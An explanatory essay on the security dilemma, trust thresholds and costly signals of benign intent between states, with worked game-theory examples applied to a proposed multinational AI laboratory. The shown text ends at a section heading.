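# Reassurance and costly signals of benign intent between mutually suspicious states

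## Why states with peaceful aims distrust each other

In international relations, reassurance is action a state takes to try to make another more confident that it is trustworthy. States need it because they cannot see each other's aims, and this uncertainty can spoil projects that every participant wants. For example, two states might jointly run an AI laboratory. Each would gladly leave the shared model alone if it knew the other would too, but each fears that the other will secretly tamper with the model. Either may then hold back its best researchers or keep a rival project running at home, which gives its partner another reason for distrust if the partner notices.

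A joint AI lab is a laboratory in which several states fund, staff and oversee the training of one advanced AI model. Proposals differ mainly over who would belong. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, adapting a single base model separately for each country, and splitting the computing power for running it roughly equally. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of countries it calls AI bridge powers. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project founded by nine democracies, in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) uses the high-containment laboratories that handle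 the most dangerous pathogens as a model for operating rules.

### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, started from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. He illustrated the result with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters all like stag best, but they can trap one only if everyone stays at his post. If one hunter leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats something, while those still waiting for the stag go hungry. So a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will chase the rabbit, even though he would rather have stag. He may doubt them without thinking any of them greedy, because he thinks that one has misunderstood the plan or distrusts another member of the group. If he voices his suspicion, he makes the others more likely to leave.

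Unlike the hunters, states also face the problem that many of the steps they take for their own safety make others less safe. Jervis reserved the term "security dilemma" for this problem. Householders can bar their windows without threatening their neighbours, but Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid coasts and seize colonies. The British believed Germany's new fleet was aimed at them. Jervis thought they were right, but they often overlooked how vulnerable their own fleet already made German trade.

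A British army memorandum of 1903 compared three outcomes for railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan: Britain alone builds a line, Russia alone builds one, or both do. It favored building, because the worst outcome by far was for Russia alone to have a railway. It left out the possibility that neither side would build.

A joint AI lab would face the dilemma as soon as its members discussed where to put the computers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers the worry that bringing allies into a US-led project would make espionage or sabotage easier. The suggested remedy is to keep the computing clusters inside the United States, under the protection of its national security agencies. This makes the United States safer but leaves its allies exposed to a host that could seize the finished system. To guard against that, Forethought proposes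 giving every founding member's leadership a kill switch and encrypting the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that unlocking them would take two thirds of the founders acting together. But a kill switch would also let an ally halt the project, and Forethought concedes that more participants could make information security harder. Each of these precautions is a hedge, a protective step in case a partner proves exploitative, that leaves some other member more exposed.

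Scholars disagree about how much conflict fear explains. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, trace the idea that fear causes war to Thucydides and Hobbes, and its modern form to John Herz and Herbert Butterfield around 1950. Offensive realists, most notably John Mearsheimer, argue that states can never be sure of each other's intentions, so they must prepare for the worst. Their critics reply that uncertainty comes in degrees and that states can reduce it. Settling who is right in a given case requires specifying how much trust is enough.

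### Types, trust and payoffs

Formal models first sort states into types according to their aims, which other states cannot observe directly. A trustworthy state (also called "benign" or "security-seeking") prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner's cooperation. An exploitative state (also called "hostile" or "greedy") has the opposite preference. Trust, written t, is the probability one state assigns to the other being trustworthy. This definition comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd, whose models dominate this field.

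In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) assigned simple numbers to the two types to test Kydd's theory in the laboratory. Each state chooses to cooperate or defect before seeing the other's choice. In a joint AI lab, cooperating would mean contributing fully and not tampering with the model. Defecting would range from withholding staff as a hedge to tampering with the model.

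| Outcome | Payoff to a trustworthy state | Payoff to an exploitative state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (C) | 2 | 1 |
| It defects, partner cooperates (T) | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect (D) | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, partner defects (S) | −1 | −1 |

An exploitative state does better by defecting whatever its partner does, since it gets 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. A trustworthy state prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. It loses just as much as an exploitative state when it cooperates and the other side cheats, so it will defect if it is frightened enough. From outside, its conduct then looks the same as an exploitative state's.

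The starting level of trust is an assumption in these models. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that in practice much of it comes from past conflict, and cite evidence about ethnic groups. Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, for instance, found in 2011 that members of African ethnic groups that slave traders had raided heavily are still less trusting today. It is less clear how far this applies to governments, which have intelligence services and change their leaders.

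Some scholars object to treating trust as a probability. Wheeler (2008) draws on the philosopher Martin Hollis, who argued that a pure egoist can never pass up a profitable chance to exploit someone, whereas trust requires people willing to set their own advantage aside. On this view, Kydd's models describe prediction, not trust. The objection fits the everyday meaning of trust, but it is weaker against the models, because the trustworthy state in the table likes mutual cooperation best and so gives nothing up by honouring a bargain. Its partner needs to know whether it really has those preferences, and that is a question of fact to which a probability can sensibly apply.

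### The trust threshold

Suppose a trustworthy state expects a trustworthy partner to cooperate and an exploitative one to defect. If it cooperates, it gets C with probability t and S with probability 1 − t. If it defects, it gets T with probability t and D otherwise. Cooperation is at least as good when

tC + (1 − t)S ≥ tT + (1 − t)D.

Collecting terms gives t(C − T) ≥ (1 − t)(D − S). The left side is what the state gains by cooperating with a partner that turns out to be trustworthy, and the right side is what it loses to one that does not, each weighted by its probability. Solving for t gives the trust threshold, the lowest level of trust at which a trustworthy state does better by cooperating than by protecting itself:

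t* = (D − S) / ((C − T) + (D − S)).

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (0 + 1) / ((2 − 1) + (0 + 1)), or 1/2. A state with trust of 0.4 expects 0.2 from cooperating and 0.4 from defecting, so it defects. A state with trust of 0.6 expects 0.8 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting, so it cooperates. Two trustworthy states with trust of 0.4 in each other will therefore both defect, which is reasonable given what each knows. Each gets 0, although mutual cooperation would have given each of them 2.

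The threshold depends on the payoffs, especially the loss from being cheated, which Jervis thought was the strongest force behind the security dilemma. If S falls from −1 to −3, the threshold rises to 0.75, and at −10 it passes 0.9. Jervis compared Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, an island that could safely wait until an aggressor had revealed its intentions, with Austria, which had strong neighbours on every side and could not. The offensive realist claim that states should "assume the worst" is hard to defend if it is about beliefs, since a state with trust of 0.7 would have to act as though it had none. It is more plausible if it is about stakes, because even a fairly trusting government may decline to cooperate when a single betrayal could end its state's independence. Advanced AI could create such stakes. Forethought thinks that states that believed powerful AI was close would see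 themselves as risking total disempowerment if others developed it first.

Safeguards can lower the threshold of trust needed for cooperation. If split weights and kill switches reduced the loss from a partner's betrayal from 1 to 0.25, the threshold would drop to 0.2, and cooperation would make sense even for members whose trust in each other had not increased.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky, who write the same condition as an upper limit on mistrust, show that both states must meet it for cooperation. If everyone knows that state A is trustworthy, but A puts the probability that B is trustworthy at only 0.3, A defects out of caution. B expects this and defects too, although it has no doubts about A's character. Even when both states are above the threshold, they can still keep defecting if each expects the other to. Yoder and Haynes follow Kydd in setting that possibility aside, because states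 with enough trust would, in their view, be unlikely to settle on the worse of two available outcomes.

Timing also affects whether a state cooperates. If one state moves first and its partner will see the move and answer in kind, the first mover cannot defect alone, so defecting earns it 0 for certain. Cooperating is then worthwhile whenever 3t − 1 is above zero, which lowers the first mover's threshold to 1/3. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this advantage disappears once the partner is likely enough to misread a peaceful move as a hostile one.

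### Learning from a gesture

Trust below the threshold need not stay there. A state can watch what its partner does and revise its estimate by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose that A's trust in B is 0.3 and that B makes some conciliatory gesture, such as letting inspectors into a site it had kept closed. Suppose also that trustworthy states make this gesture 80% of the time and exploitative states 20% of the time. Before the event, the chance that B was trustworthy and would make the gesture was 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The chance that B was exploitative and would make it anyway was 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A's new level of trust is the first figure as a share of the total:

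0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63.

A's trust is now above the threshold of 1/2, so A can cooperate if B trusts A enough in return. If exploitative states instead made the gesture 60% of the time, the second figure would be 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and A's trust would rise only to 0.24 / 0.66 = 0.36. B does the same thing in both cases and A watches it equally closely, but the gesture is weaker evidence in the second case because a state with bad aims is more likely to make it. If trustworthy states make the gesture 80% of the time, exploitative states must make it no more than about 34% of the time for this one gesture to raise A's trust to the threshold.

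Making no gesture is also evidence of a state's intentions. In the first case, A's trust would have fallen from 0.3 to about 0.10 if B had made none. A peaceful state can also lose trust when the other side misreads its actions. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a peaceful act sometimes looks aggressive to the other side, but an aggressive act never looks peaceful. If a peaceful act looks aggressive one time in ten and trust starts at 0.7, a single act that looks aggressive lowers trust to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.30), or about 0.19.

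Governments have to estimate these percentages from what they know of the other side's incentives, and two analysts in the same ministry may disagree. Still, the formula shows that they should be debating how tempting the same gesture would have been to an exploitative state.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A declaration of peaceful intent is the easiest gesture, but it usually achieves little. It is cheap talk, meaning a statement that any type of state can make without loss. An exploitative state has every reason to offer such assurances, because a partner that believes them will cooperate and give it a payoff of 2 instead of 0. If both types are equally likely to offer them, the two percentages in Bayes' rule are equal and trust stays at 0.3. Words can still help states that already trust each other enough, by assuring each that the other expects to cooperate. Goldstein and Salib consider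 a simple promise by the United States and China to share their best AI models. They propose a joint lab instead because such a promise lacks credibility. Either state could build a better model in secret and share the inferior one.

A costly signal is an act that reveals whether a state is trustworthy or exploitative, because an exploitative state loses more by it. The usual example is a cut in offensive weapons, since the means of conquest matter most to a state that wants to conquer. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that the signal must be costly for a dishonest sender but need not be for an honest one. If an act strains both types' budgets equally, and both would therefore undertake it equally often, the observer learns nothing about which type it faces.

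The payoff table shows why such acts can exist. Both types of state lose 1 by cooperating with a partner that defects. If the partner cooperates, the trustworthy state gains 1 by cooperating too, while the exploitative state gives up the 1 it could have gained by cheating. Cooperation is therefore always a better gamble for the trustworthy state than for the exploitative one. This difference is the core of Kydd's theory in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), which holds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Some formal work has reached more pessimistic conclusions, notably a 2013 model by Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay, but Yoder and Haynes point out that the states in that model can only talk.

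In a separating outcome, the two types act differently, so their actions reveal which type they are. If every trustworthy state made a given gesture and no exploitative state did, seeing the gesture once would raise trust from 0.3 to 1. In a pooling outcome, both types act alike and nobody learns anything, either because the gesture is so easy that both make it or so dangerous that neither will. The 80/20 example falls between the two, as most real gestures probably do. Which outcome occurs depends largely on how much is at stake in the gesture. Kydd studied this question with a two-round game in which the first round serves to build trust for the second.

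### Reassurance and coercive bargaining

States also use costly acts to frighten each other, and the same government may need both to frighten and to reassure. A state that wants to reassure another tries to show that their aims are compatible, while in coercive bargaining it tries to show that it will fight for something they both want. Yoder distinguishes the two by how a state is tempted to lie. A state that needs to reassure has reason to understate its ambitions so that others lower their guard, whereas one that is bargaining has reason to overstate how much it wants the disputed prize and how far it would go to get it, so that others concede more.

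According to Yoder, reassurance makes sense for a state only under three conditions. The other side must be unsure of the state's aims. The two sides' aims must not conflict so badly that the state would rather seize what it wants immediately. The other side must also be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the state, because otherwise the state would have no reason to calm its fears. The members of a joint AI lab could easily meet the last condition, since any of them might withdraw money, staff or chips.

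Yoder judges reassurance to be harder than showing resolve. A state that is determined to fight can often show it without leaving itself worse off overall. The best-known gestures of good faith, such as disarming, leave even an honest state more vulnerable, so honest states hesitate to make them, and their hesitation makes it easier for dishonest states to pass as honest. The receiver may also be unable to tell which issue a gesture concerns. A concession on something that matters little to the receiver is weak evidence of the sender's aims on the issues that matter most.

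The two activities can also overlap. The United States bargains with China over Taiwan while remaining uncertain about what China wants from the wider economic order. The strategist Thomas Schelling observed that even a plain threat contains a promise, because "stop or I'll shoot" works only on someone who believes that stopping will prevent the shot. A joint AI lab might begin with threats of this kind. Forethought lists several that other countries could use to bring the United States into a shared project, including a threat to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. A government that makes such a threat benefits from seeming ready to carry it out. But once it joins the project, it has to convince partners who remember the threat that it will not use its access to the shared model against them.

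## Telling a spiral of fear from real hostility

When a partner arms, threatens or withholds help, a government first has to judge why. A frightened state and an ambitious one can take the same hostile-looking step, but concessions that would calm the frightened state may encourage the ambitious one.

### Two models of how conflicts grow

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two ways in which states blunder into war. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a 2017 MIT OpenCourseWare handout, compares them. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes another, expecting it to behave better, but the pressure frightens or angers the other state, which becomes more aggressive. The first state concludes that it was too mild and adds pressure. In such a spiral, each side's hedges lower the other's trust and provoke further hedges,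 and two states with only minor differences can end up at war. Concessions would have been safer.

In the deterrence model, standing firm from the beginning is safer than conceding. A state that receives a concession concludes that its threats worked, so it makes more of them. When its opponent finally stands firm, the state does not believe the warning and may go far enough to start a war.

Under the payoffs used so far, the two errors are equally bad, so the trust threshold is 1/2. Real errors also have later consequences, since misplaced firmness gives a frightened state a reason to hedge again, and a misplaced concession can strengthen an exploitative one. According to the handout, concessions are most dangerous when the other state is strong, because a strong state is more likely to credit its own threats for the concession, and when the thing conceded would help it take more. In a joint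 AI lab, a full copy of the model weights would help it take more, while a tour of a data centre probably would not.

Some states are both hostile and afraid. In *Fear Factor* (2024), a Foreign Affairs essay, Charles Glaser suggests that Russia may have had designs on Ukraine before NATO moved towards admitting it, and that this move then made Russia insecure as well. Other analysts think Russia's talk of insecurity was a pretext. If Glaser is right, restraint would have tempted Russia and a military build-up would have alarmed it, so the West probably never had a good way to prevent the invasion. NATO offered Ukraine the prospect of membership but did not admit it, which may have frightened Russia without deterring it.

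### Why hedging raises suspicion

Scholars often explained spirals by psychology, arguing that leaders overlook how threatening their own conduct looks and so mistake the other side's reaction for unprovoked malice. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) pointed out that Jervis had not really explained how rational states could spiral. If a state cannot infer a rival's intentions from the rival's weapons, new weapons should not change its view of those intentions.

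*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd 1997) models an arms race in which each state is unsure of the other's aims and of how much the other fears it. Each gathers some intelligence about its rival, which leaves it either trusting or fearful, and then decides whether to build arms. In the case that produces a spiral, exploitative states and fearful trustworthy states build, but trustworthy states that feel safe do not. A state that sees its rival build cannot rule out that the rival is acting from fear, but it can rule out that the rival is trustworthy and feels safe. Exploitative states then make up a larger share of the remaining possibilities, so even an unbiased observer becomes more suspicious.

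Suppose that A's trust in B starts at 0.7, that trustworthy states hedge half the time and that exploitative states always hedge. When A sees B hedge, Bayes' rule gives

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54.

A second hedge by B lowers A's trust to 0.175 / 0.475 = 0.37, which is below the threshold of 1/2. A now hedges as well, even if B is trustworthy and hedged only because it received alarming intelligence. B then has to make the same calculation about A.

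The second step assumes that each hedge comes from a fresh scare. Suppose instead that one alarming report causes both hedges, so that a frightened state hedges every time and a calm one never does. The first hedge still lowers A's trust to 0.54, but the second leaves it there, because any state that hedged once would have hedged again. An analyst who counts each year of a ten-year shipbuilding programme as a new provocation will therefore become too suspicious. Trust also falls more slowly when fear is common. If trustworthy states hedge 90% of the time, A's trust is still just above 1/2 after eight separate hedges.

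The American "pivot to Asia" under President Obama is an example of this mechanism. According to Glaser, the United States moved more forces to the region because China's conventional strength was growing. China believed that the United States was already safe and that the American forces already there were ample for their stated purpose, so it took the additional ones as a sign of hostility.

The same logic can build trust. If exploitative states always hedge, a state that declines to hedge even once cannot be exploitative, so trust in it rises to 1. Kydd found that weak states, and states with the most to lose from an arms race or a war, are the most likely to show good intentions by not building weapons.

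### Misreading and memory

In the calculation above, A sees B's hedge correctly, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky study what happens over many rounds when states misread each other. They distinguish misperception, a mistaken reading of an act, from misunderstanding, which arises when the state that acted does not know how the other side read the act. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, most Americans thought the visit changed nothing, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

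In this model, two states take turns moving first. The second state observes the move, sometimes mistaking a peaceful one for a hostile one, and responds. Exploitative states never move peacefully. Suppose two states, A and B, are both trustworthy, each starts with trust of 0.7 in the other, and one peaceful move in ten looks hostile. A opens peacefully, but B misreads the move. B's trust in A drops to 0.19, as in the earlier example, and B makes a hostile move on its own turn.

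If A knows about B's error, A can explain B's hostility, and its trust in B stays at 0.7. A keeps moving peacefully until B reads a move correctly and then knows for certain that A is trustworthy. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two trustworthy states in this position will eventually settle into peace.

If A does not know about the error, it sees only a hostile move. There are two innocent explanations, that B misread A's earlier move or that A has just misread B's, and the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. A's trust therefore falls to

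(0.7 × 0.19) / (0.7 × 0.19 + 0.3) = 0.133 / 0.433 = 0.31.

With this error rate, a state that moves first needs trust of at least 0.37, so A turns hostile too. From then on, both a trustworthy and an exploitative state would be hostile in its position, so neither side learns anything more. The two remain in conflict permanently because of one mistake.

In a third version, each generation of leaders knows the latest move but not how the quarrel began. After enough rounds, leaders reason that an accident would probably have started a conflict by now, so the conflict is weak evidence about the other side, and they try peace again. With the same numbers, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formulas imply that leaders try peace every third round, and that two trustworthy states still spend about 19% of rounds in conflict. If misreadings became ten times rarer, leaders would be slower to blame a conflict on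 an accident and would try peace only every 25th round, so conflict would still fill about 12% of rounds. As misreadings become rarer still, that share levels off at about 11%.

Colombia's civil wars are their main example of such cycles. Liberals and Conservatives fought repeatedly between 1851 and 1902, then were more peaceful for about four decades. In 1948 the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán set off riots in Bogotá, which the Conservatives took for a Liberal move against them, and a long civil war followed. Hard-line leaders negotiated a power-sharing agreement in 1957, so peace did not require more moderate aims. The case fits the model but does not test it against other explanations, such as changes in what each party stood to gain.

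The states in these models care only about the current round, so they never make a peaceful move for the sake of later rounds. A more patient leader might. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of Nelson Mandela, who at the 1995 World Cup wore the jersey of South Africa's rugby team, which had until then been associated with apartheid. Members of a joint AI lab could also avoid a spiral of fear by promptly telling one another how they interpreted an incident, though an exploitative member could pretend to be alarmed.

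### Why talk may not end the fear

Telling the other side how one sees things works only if the other side has reason to believe it. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, show how talk can fail even between states that are sure of each other's good character. In their model, the states are unsure whether military technology favours attack or defence, and each gets its own slightly inaccurate reading. If technology favours defence, each state wants to answer cooperation with cooperation, but if it favours attack, each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

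A state with a low enough reading is sure that attack has the advantage, so it defects. A state with a slightly higher reading knows that its rival's reading is as likely to be below its own as above, so it puts the chance that the rival will defect at about one half or more. If it will cooperate only when it is more than half sure that the rival will, it defects too. The same reasoning then applies to a state whose reading is slightly higher again, and so on, so no reading is ever high enough for cooperation. If a state must be 60% sure, for example, each step raises the reading it needs by a fifth of the largest possible error. Two states can therefore both defect even when each is certain that defence has the advantage and that the other knows it.

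The result requires a threshold above 1/2. The payoffs used so far put it exactly at 1/2, and cooperation can survive if the threshold is lower. Acharya and Ramsay think their assumptions fit the outbreak of the First World War better than that of the Second, because governments in 1914 misjudged the advantage of attacking, while Germany in 1939 wanted to overturn the existing order.

Acharya and Ramsay then let the states talk before acting. The messages are cheap talk, because each state wants the other to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself. They prove that talk does not help the states cooperate in several versions of the game, including one where only one state sends messages and can choose among any finite number of them. They have no general proof, however, and Baliga and Sjöström found in 2004 that talk can help when states are unsure of each other's costs of arming.

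Acharya and Ramsay acknowledge that they left out costly signals, which they suspect would work in many situations. Their result is therefore a reason to discount declarations, but it does not show that states cannot escape the security dilemma. It is also a reason to be cautious about inferring motives, because every state in the model defects, so an observer learns nothing about a state's aims from its defection.

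### How often suspicion is correct

Kydd calls a spiral between two trustworthy states tragic, because both wanted peace and would have kept it if they had known each other's aims. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he argues that such spirals are possible but probably account for few of the conflicts we see. Growing suspicion is often correct, because exploitative states hedge more and are therefore more likely to become distrusted.

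If 70% of states in the earlier example are trustworthy and states are paired at random, then in 49 of every 100 pairs both states are trustworthy, in 42 only one is, and in 9 neither is. If trustworthy states hedge half the time, both sides hedge twice in about 3 of the wholly trustworthy pairs, 10 or 11 of the mixed pairs, and all 9 of the wholly exploitative pairs. Only the wholly trustworthy pairs are tragic, and they make up about 14% of these roughly 23 pairs. If a single lasting scare causes both of a trustworthy state's hedges, the tragic share roughly doubles, to 29%. It would rise further if hedges provoked hedges, but it could not exceed 49%, the share of wholly trustworthy pairs at the start.

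Philip Arena, reviewing Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, accepts this reasoning but doubts Kydd's conclusion about his main historical case, that in the early Cold War the United States was trustworthy and the Soviet Union was not. In Kydd's model, stronger states are more likely to expand, and the United States had an unprecedented military advantage after 1945. Arena also notes that Kydd often infers how the Soviet Union would treat the United States from how it treated other states, although most of his models concern trust between two particular states.

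Acemoglu and Wolitzky object that Kydd's prediction holds for a single encounter but can fail over many. In the short-memory version of their model, better information makes tragic conflicts start less often but last longer. Rosato, in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, finds that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete because of it. If so, competition by a great power is weak evidence of ambition. The disagreement is about how often trustworthy states hedge, which probably depends on how exposed they are. A government judging a particular rival therefore has to look closely at what that rival has done.

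### Tests for a hostile-looking act

One test is whether a hedge protects the state that makes it. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, applied this test to the German fleet before the First World War. Jervis reports Grey's argument that if the German navy became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. On this view, Germany did not need the fleet to survive. But the fleet did have some defensive use, because German trade was so exposed to the British navy.

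Offensive weapons do not prove ambition either. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* lists reasons a state that wants only security might buy them: attack may be much easier than defence, the state may have allies to protect or lost ground to retake, or the threat of a counter-attack may deter. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both put several warheads on each missile to make themselves more secure, but in Glaser's view both would have been safer if neither had done so. An act is stronger evidence of hostility when it gives the state almost no protection. For example, a member of a joint AI lab might keep a small project at home as a fallback in case the partnership fails, but it is harder to see how secretly making the shared model worse at its partners' languages would protect it.

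Observers can judge whether a hedge reflects only fear by comparing it with the alternatives. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, Glaser asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to achieve security. If a cheaper or less threatening measure would have protected the state equally well, ambition becomes a more likely explanation. A false account of the hedge's purpose also makes ambition more likely, though the leaders may simply be foolish. The Kaiser told a Daily Telegraph reporter that Germany was building its navy against Japan, a preposterous claim that, as Kydd notes, only worsened relations with Britain.

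The observer has to judge the other state's behavior from that state's position. A well-protected state can wait safely, as Britain could after the Napoleonic Wars, so an early hedge by such a state is more suspicious than the same hedge by an exposed one. Kydd finds that weak states are especially likely to refrain from arming, which complicates this comparison, because a weak state may be too exposed to wait but may also have too little to gain from an arms race. States can also easily underestimate how frightening their own forces look, as the United States may have done with its pivot to Asia.

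One way to tell a frightened state from an exploitative one is to see whether it eases its hedge when the threat to it eases. A frightened state has less reason to maintain its protection once the danger has passed, whereas an exploitative state may see a chance to take advantage. Suppose A's trust has fallen to 0.37 and A then withdraws some forces from B's border. If trustworthy states respond by easing their hedges 60% of the time and exploitative states 20% of the time, easing by B raises A's trust to 0.64, and no easing lowers it to 0.23.

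This test is the most informative, but A must give up some protection to run it, and a state with little margin of safety may be unable to do so. B may also have innocent reasons not to respond. It may have missed or misread the withdrawal, or it may worry about A's next government, since, as Jervis observes, leaders cannot bind their successors. A can allow for this by making the change easy to see and giving B time to respond. If B is both frightened and ambitious, it may ease its hedges only partly, and A would then have reason to continue its restraint while keeping enough force to deter an attack.

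## How large a gesture must be to show good faith

A state gives up some protection when it eases its hedges to see how a partner responds or makes a gesture to prove its own good faith. In both cases it must decide how much to risk, because an exploitative state will copy a gesture that risks too little and a trustworthy state will not dare to make one that risks too much. Kydd analysed this choice in his two-round reassurance game, first published in 2000 and developed in his 2005 book. He concluded that a gesture of the right size exists however low trust is, but offensive realists doubt that states can find it.

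### The reassurance game

Two states play two rounds, choosing simultaneously in each whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are the same as before. A trustworthy state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from cheating, which means defecting while its partner cooperates. An exploitative state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from cheating. Either type gets 0 if both defect and −1 if its partner cheats it. A stakes weight, α, multiplies every first-round payoff and sets how much that round matters relative to the second, main round. Both states start with the same level of trust, t. After the first round, each sees what the other did and updates its trust by Bayes' rule.

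For example, the members of a joint AI lab might train a small model together before the main one. If the small model mattered half as much to them as the main one, the weight α would be 0.5. A trustworthy member would gain 1 if the pilot succeeded and lose 0.5 if its partner tampered with the model. The weight depends on the stakes, not on spending, so an expensive ceremony at which nobody could gain or lose by cheating would have a weight of about zero.

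An exploitative state defects in the main round whatever has happened before, because no round follows. A trustworthy state cooperates if its trust has reached the threshold of 1/2 and it expects a trustworthy partner to cooperate too. The first round matters because it can move trust across that threshold.

### The separating window

Suppose trustworthy states cooperate in the first round and exploitative states defect. Cooperation then raises trust to 1 and defection lowers it to 0. Two states that both cooperated will cooperate again in the main round, and any other pair will defect. This pattern can last only if neither type would do better by switching.

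An exploitative state might imitate a trustworthy one. In the first round this costs it α whatever its partner does, because it gets α instead of 2α from a cooperator and −α instead of 0 from a defector. In return, a trustworthy partner will cooperate with it in the main round, where it can cheat for a payoff of 2. Since the partner is trustworthy with probability t, imitation brings in 2t on average. An exploitative state therefore declines to imitate when

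α ≥ 2t.

A trustworthy state compares cooperating with defecting in the same way. In the first round, cooperation gains it α if the partner is trustworthy, since it gets 2α instead of α, and loses it α if the partner is exploitative. With a trustworthy partner it also leads to mutual cooperation in the main round, worth 2. The state dares to cooperate when

tα + 2t ≥ (1 − t)α.

Collecting terms gives α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t. If trust is 1/2 or more, this always holds. If trust is below 1/2, it holds when

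α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

The separating window is the range of weights that meets both conditions. At t = 1/3, it runs from 0.67 to 2. With a weight of 1, a trustworthy state expects a total of 0.67 over the two rounds if it cooperates in the first round and 0.33 if it defects. An exploitative state expects 0.33 if it cooperates and 0.67 if it defects.

| Trust (t) | Smallest weight that deters imitation | Largest weight a trustworthy state will risk | Width of window |
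|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Subtracting one limit from the other gives the width of the window, 4t² / (1 − 2t). The width shrinks quickly as trust, t, falls, because t is squared in the numerator. Halving trust from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the width by a factor of more than five.

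The lower limit also falls as trust falls, because an exploitative state can deceive only a trustworthy partner. When it thinks its partner is probably exploitative too, it expects to gain little from deception and will give up little to attempt it. At trust of 1/3, however, a pilot worth a tenth of the main project is still far below the 0.67 needed, because an exploitative state would gain much more by cheating later than it would give up by behaving well in the pilot.

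The window never closes completely as long as trust is above zero. Compared with defecting, cooperating at first is worth 2t − α to an exploitative state and 2t − α + 2tα to a trustworthy one. The extra term, 2tα, arises because a trustworthy state gains α by cooperating with a cooperator, while an exploitative state loses α. Because this term is positive, some weights attract trustworthy states and repel exploitative ones. This is the formal version of Kydd's condition that trustworthy states be more willing to take risks for mutual cooperation. The window is narrow at low trust because t and α are both small, which makes their product tiny.

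### Gestures outside the window

Trust and the stakes weight together determine which of four outcomes occurs.

| Outcome | Trust and stakes | First round | Main round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types cooperate at first | t at least 1/2, α below 2t | Everyone cooperates | Trustworthy states cooperate and exploitative states cheat |
| Exploitative states sometimes imitate | t below 1/2, α below 2t | Trustworthy states cooperate, and some exploitative states do | Trustworthy states cooperate some of the time, and exploitative states defect |
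| The types separate | α inside the window | Trustworthy states cooperate and exploitative states defect | Pairs of trustworthy states cooperate, and all others defect |
| Both types defect | t below 1/2, α above 2t/(1 − 2t) | Everyone defects | Everyone defects |

When trust is already high, a small gesture reveals nothing. If trust is t = 0.7 and the first round's weight is α = 0.5, an exploitative state gives up 0.5 by cooperating in the first round and expects to gain 1.4 in the main round, so it cooperates just as a trustworthy state would. Trust stays at 0.7, which is enough for trustworthy states to cooperate in the main round, where exploitative partners cheat them 30% of the time. The first round would expose exploitative states only if its weight were at least 1.4, which would make it more important than the main round. States with this much trust may sensibly go straight to the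 main round.

When trust is low and the gesture is small, exploitative states cannot all imitate, or all refuse to. If none did, the gesture would be fully convincing and imitation would pay. If all did, trust would stay below 1/2, trustworthy states would defect in the main round, and imitation would earn nothing. So exploitative states imitate some of the time. At t = 1/3 and α = 0.5, one stable pattern has them do so one time in four. Bayes' rule then raises trust after a cooperative move to

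(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4) = 2/3.

In this pattern, trustworthy states cooperate in the main round three-quarters of the time. The chance that a state's partner will cooperate is therefore 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, which makes the state just willing to cooperate itself. An exploitative state is indifferent about imitating the gesture, because it loses 0.5 by doing so and gains 2 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 0.5. The gesture raises trust, but some states that make it will cheat later.

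If the gesture is too large, trustworthy states refuse to make it. At t = 1/3 and α = 3, cooperating at first would leave a trustworthy state worse off by 0.33 on average, so it defects, as an exploitative state would. Neither state learns whether the other is trustworthy, and two trustworthy states end up in lasting conflict. A joint AI lab could fail this way if it began by asking its members to hand over their most advanced models.

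The table leaves out the case in which each state defects because it expects the other to. Yoder and Haynes exclude this case here for the further reason that cooperation in the first round also shows each state what the other plans to do in the second, which helps them coordinate.

### Whether a safe gesture can convince

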